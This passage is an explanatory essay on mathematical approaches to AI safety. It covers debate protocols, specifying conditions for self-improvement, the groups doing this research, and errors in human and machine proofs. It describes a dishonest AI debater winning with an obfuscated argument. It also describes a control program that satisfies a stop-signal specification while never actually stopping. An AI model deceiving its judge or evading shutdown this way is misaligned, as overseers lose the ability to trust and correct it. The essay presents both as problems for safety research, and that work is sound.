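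### Writing down the conditions

Proofs about the surrounding machinery still need a specification. Ammann proposes specifying the states a system must not enter, which is easier than specifying everything people value. This works for something like a water level, but people have trouble agreeing on what to rule out for recursive self-improvement as a whole.

One member of the working group that Conitzer joined in October 2026 dropped out because he could not imagine any reasonable list of conditions for going ahead. The others soon found they disagreed about what they were setting conditions for. Some steps in building a new model already need little human work, and it was unclear whether the process counts as recursive self-improvement if people still have to supply the hardware or approve each step.

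Conitzer thinks that members disagreed more deeply about what the result would be. Some seemed to expect a much stronger version of present AI, which breaks into computers and proves theorems but affects the physical world only through existing channels. Better computer security makes sense as a condition for that kind of AI. Others imagined an AI that runs factories and sends out space probes for reasons people could still follow. A third possibility is an AI that understands the world in ways people cannot. Asking people for feedback might then be like asking a dog that has never been abroad whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey.

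The conditions also differ in whether a proof could establish them. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, so part of the security condition could become a theorem about software. Specifying a ban on space probes requires a model of what an AI could build and how it might get others to build it. The condition that people deeply understand how to align advanced AI is about people, so no proof about a program could establish it.

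If the AI's concepts are beyond human understanding, even a carefully written specification may fail, because its terms may not match anything in the AI's picture of the world. Hibbard's agent and the reporter in the diamond vault face the same problem on a smaller scale. Conitzer does not know how anyone would argue that this outcome is unlikely. He is not satisfied with the simpler conditions, such as better computer security, and first wants a coherent way to think about what the process could produce.

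## What mathematicians contribute

Conitzer cannot reason about what self-improvement might produce because nobody has defined it precisely enough. Much of mathematicians' work on unbuilt designs is supplying such definitions. They turn a vague worry into a statement that could be proved or refuted, look for the smallest example that breaks a design, and identify which assumption a proof depends on. Research on AI debate went through each of these steps between 2018 and 2026.

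### A debate with a proof

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses the worry that people cannot judge the work of an AI that knows far more than they do. It proposes training two AIs against each other. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

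To prove a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one AI presents an answer with supporting evidence, this judge can settle the problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. If two AIs debate and both play optimally, the judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a program can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

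The proof is short because logicians had already shown that every PSPACE problem can be written as a game between two players. The answer to the problem is "yes" exactly when there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, until the game ends in a position that passes a quick check. One debater, Alice, makes these moves and the other, Bob, makes the replies, so Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is "yes".

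Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 100. There are 25, but Alice claims 26. She then has to say how many lie below 50 and how many above. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a half where her count is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after at most seven rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test one number for primality. Counting the primes among all numbers of up to 300 digits would take about 1,000 rounds of debate.

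However, Bob can find the wrong half only if he knows the correct counts. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10¹⁵⁰ steps for numbers of up to 300 digits. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming optimal play, which here requires unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues say they intend their results about complexity classes only as analogies.

### A lie that neither debater can locate

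In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can win when both debaters have limited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number *x* that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to find its factors. Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *x* into, say, 100 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these 100 claims is false. Bob knows this, but he would have to factor *x* to find out which one. If he guesses, he has a 99% chance of challenging a true claim and losing. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, but she can still win, even though both of them know that *x* is not prime.

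*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. A programmer AI, for instance, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works.

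The 2025 protocol lets Bob win without finding the flaw. He gives a probability for each of Alice's claims, and Alice then has to pick a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right about the direction and loses it if she is wrong. In the example, Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. Suppose that the judge can settle any single claim at once. If Alice picks one at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low, her expected gain is

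0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Alice profits only if she knows more than Bob about where the false claim is. The full protocol repeats this over several rounds, and the human judge is asked only about the last claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth. He needs a multiple of her computation, and that multiple grows exponentially with the number of claims per round. One factor in it is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so a practical debate would need few claims per round.

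The repair makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. Suppose she has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold. A dishonest Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being right and still insist that the conclusion is false, since one of the steps might be wrong. Alice can refute him on any step, but she gains only 0.01. A judge who sees only the probabilities can't tell her argument from the dishonest one about *x*.

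Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. If each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. If 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of the 90 do, Bob can deny this only by supposing that at least 15 of the 60 are flawed. He must then give at least one of them a 25% chance of being wrong. Alice can gain 0.25 by defending that study, and ρ is only 4.

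The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the depth of the debate, however much computing power Bob has. At a depth of three, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but one in a hundred million if ρ is 100. Bob can hold a dishonest Alice's reward below any level η, but his computation grows as 1/η². To keep her reward below the minimum guaranteed to an honest Alice, he therefore needs about 150 billion times as much computation when ρ is 100 as when it is 4, other things being equal. The protocol works well for questions decided by a lot of overlapping evidence, but poorly for long deductions in which every step matters. It also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every question her argument breaks down into.

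The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities (how likely each claim is given others), and the corrected definition uses the probability of each claim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

### Who does this work

MIRI organised much of the early research. It reports that its first workshop, in November 2012, had four participants and led to Christiano's work on probabilistic logic. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists further meetings until July 2018, with participants from universities and companies such as Google. Some results were negative. In July 2013, participants studied ways of assigning probabilities that learn general laws, such as "the pump never fails", from individual cases. They proved that such a method can assign zero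 probability to true statements of a slightly more complex form, such as "after every failure, somebody eventually restarts the pump".

MIRI moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017 and later prioritized policy and public communication. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team, which worked on problems such as tiling. By September 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* was covering topics such as how to verify what people use computing power for.

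The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, took up the idea of proving AI systems safe. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) argued that testing would not be reliable enough for systems that can exploit situations beyond human experience. He reported that fewer than 0.4% of papers at leading AI conferences mentioned keywords related to proof. ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme on this basis. In a 2026 online discussion, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a commenter still recommended ARIA's work on mathematical foundations to mathematicians who wanted to work on AI safety.

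The UK AI Security Institute also funded and did theoretical research. Its Alignment Team ran the £30 million Alignment Project, and its chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, who had helped invent debate. In 2026, Irving and others from the team founded Resolution with researchers from the nonprofit Timaeus. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant has a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

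Demski and other former MIRI researchers have joined Resolution too, so one organisation now employs people from both the debate and the tiling research. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. He also thinks that most AI safety work, including theirs, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that efforts to delay it generally matter more.

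### Theorems before experiments

Resolution's founders want reasons for confidence in a superhuman AI before anyone trains it. Researchers can only experiment on weaker models, so, as the podcast host Tom Reed summarises Irving's view, experiments can only approximate superintelligence from below. Gillen points out that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they have not seen, and that AI developers lack a theory for doing the same. Resolution's founders write that a proof is "worth a thousand experiments", and researchers can also use one to decide which ideas to drop.

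Mathematicians working on this problem hope to prove that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, provided the training is long enough and meets certain assumptions. They would then try to make real training meet those assumptions as closely as possible. They do not expect to prove that neural networks are safe.

Critics object that we can learn only from work on real systems, because reality departs from every set of assumptions in ways that nobody foresaw. For example, a common way to train a network is to adjust its parameters in whatever direction reduces its error fastest. Suppose there is one parameter *z* and the error is *z*². If *z* moves continuously, it is easy to prove that it approaches zero. But a computer changes *z* in steps, each time replacing it with *z* − 2*sz*, where *s* is the step size. If *s* is 0.1, *z* shrinks by a fifth at each step, but if *s*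 is 1.1, *z* becomes −1.2*z* and the error grows without limit. The theorem about continuous motion is true, but it doesn't cover this failure, which one experiment would reveal.

Practice has often come before theory. Gamblers managed for millennia without a theory of probability. Critics of the theoretical approach conclude that researchers should arrange to have many attempts rather than try to get the first one right. This is good advice if people can recover from early failures, but researchers often turn to theory because they doubt that people could recover from a failure of self-improving AI. Theory has also sometimes come first. Logicians worked out what programs can and cannot compute before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

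Both experiments and theory have contributed to research on debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments, so researchers did not learn of the problem from theory alone. The repair came from theory, and it gives experimenters something to measure: how strongly doubt about the parts of an argument affects its conclusion.

In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter complains that many problems in the field are either ill-defined or intractable, and a working mathematician agrees. The commenter gives tiling agents as an example, because programs are so varied that it is hard to prove anything about them in general. Another participant has started Math for AI Safety, a public collection of problems. Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems for it, in eight research areas, but somebody still has to judge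 which are worth solving.

### Proofs written by machines

AI systems can now prove some of the theorems that mathematicians need. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes the first round of First Proof, a test that 11 mathematicians devised. They chose ten lemmas, small theorems used to prove larger ones, from their unreleased papers and gave everyone a week to prove them with AI.

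| System | Lemmas proved, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Best public models, in the team's own trial | 2 |
| Public models combined into networks that check each other | 3, counting the two above |
| OpenAI's model | 5 |
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed |

As many as eight of the lemmas had at least a partial solution. The companies may have used better models or undisclosed human help, although Google DeepMind's team denied any human intervention. For the second round, the organisers require access to the models so they can run the tests themselves.

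The systems also produced what Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They overstated the published results they cited, or made a crucial mistake that was hidden in a tedious calculation. The organisers found the answers so hard to check that they plan to hire anonymous reviewers.

The quantity of AI-generated mathematics has since grown. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with machine-checked proofs in Lean, the language Moser and colleagues used for their theorems about gates. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

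### Errors in published proofs

People also publish wrong proofs, but nobody has measured the rate well. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects cases, calls its evidence anecdotal. It reports that Ralph Boas, who edited a journal of reviews, thought that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong, while another mathematician guessed that about 1% of papers were seriously flawed.

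In most of the essay's examples of flawed proofs, the theorem turned out to be true. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and she could repair every result except one. But mathematicians also believed for decades that they had a proof of the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain maps have an inverse. In the 1960s, Vitushkin constructed an example that refuted all the proofs then known.

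Even a small chance of error in a proof limits how much safety it can establish. Suppose a theorem puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the proof is wrong, and in that case the chance of a disaster is one in ten. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the possible error. Small counterexamples are less exposed to this problem because anyone can check them directly. For example, it takes a minute to confirm that the chess program's perfect score is worth 10 under its new utility function.

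Most human errors can be repaired, but the same may not be true of errors by machines. The essay suggests that mathematicians have a sense of which statements are true, and that this sense guides them even when their proofs fail. A model that overstates the results it cites could just as well arrive at a false theorem as a true one.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker would have rejected the faulty proof in the first version of the 2025 paper on debate. It would have accepted both Rabin's proof and the 2018 proof. But the 2018 proof assumes that debaters play optimally, and no checker can verify whether real debaters do.

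A definition can also fail to express what its author meant. Suppose the designer of the water plant wants every control program to obey stop signals and writes the requirement as "whenever the program registers a stop signal, the pump stops within one second". A program that never registers a signal meets this requirement. Lean would accept a proof that it does, even though stop signals would never stop the pump.

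Once people have stated the design and the requirement precisely, computers can do much of the remaining work. They can search for a small counterexample, and a proof checker can show whether a proof still works without a given assumption. The checker cannot do this for one that nobody listed, such as the assumption that the program registers its signals.

Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They think today's models lack the judgment the best researchers gain from long experience, so they plan to have people work back and forth with the models and have models from different families check each other's work. They are not confident this will succeed in time, even if the models are not working against them, because mistakes in judgment can be very hard to catch.
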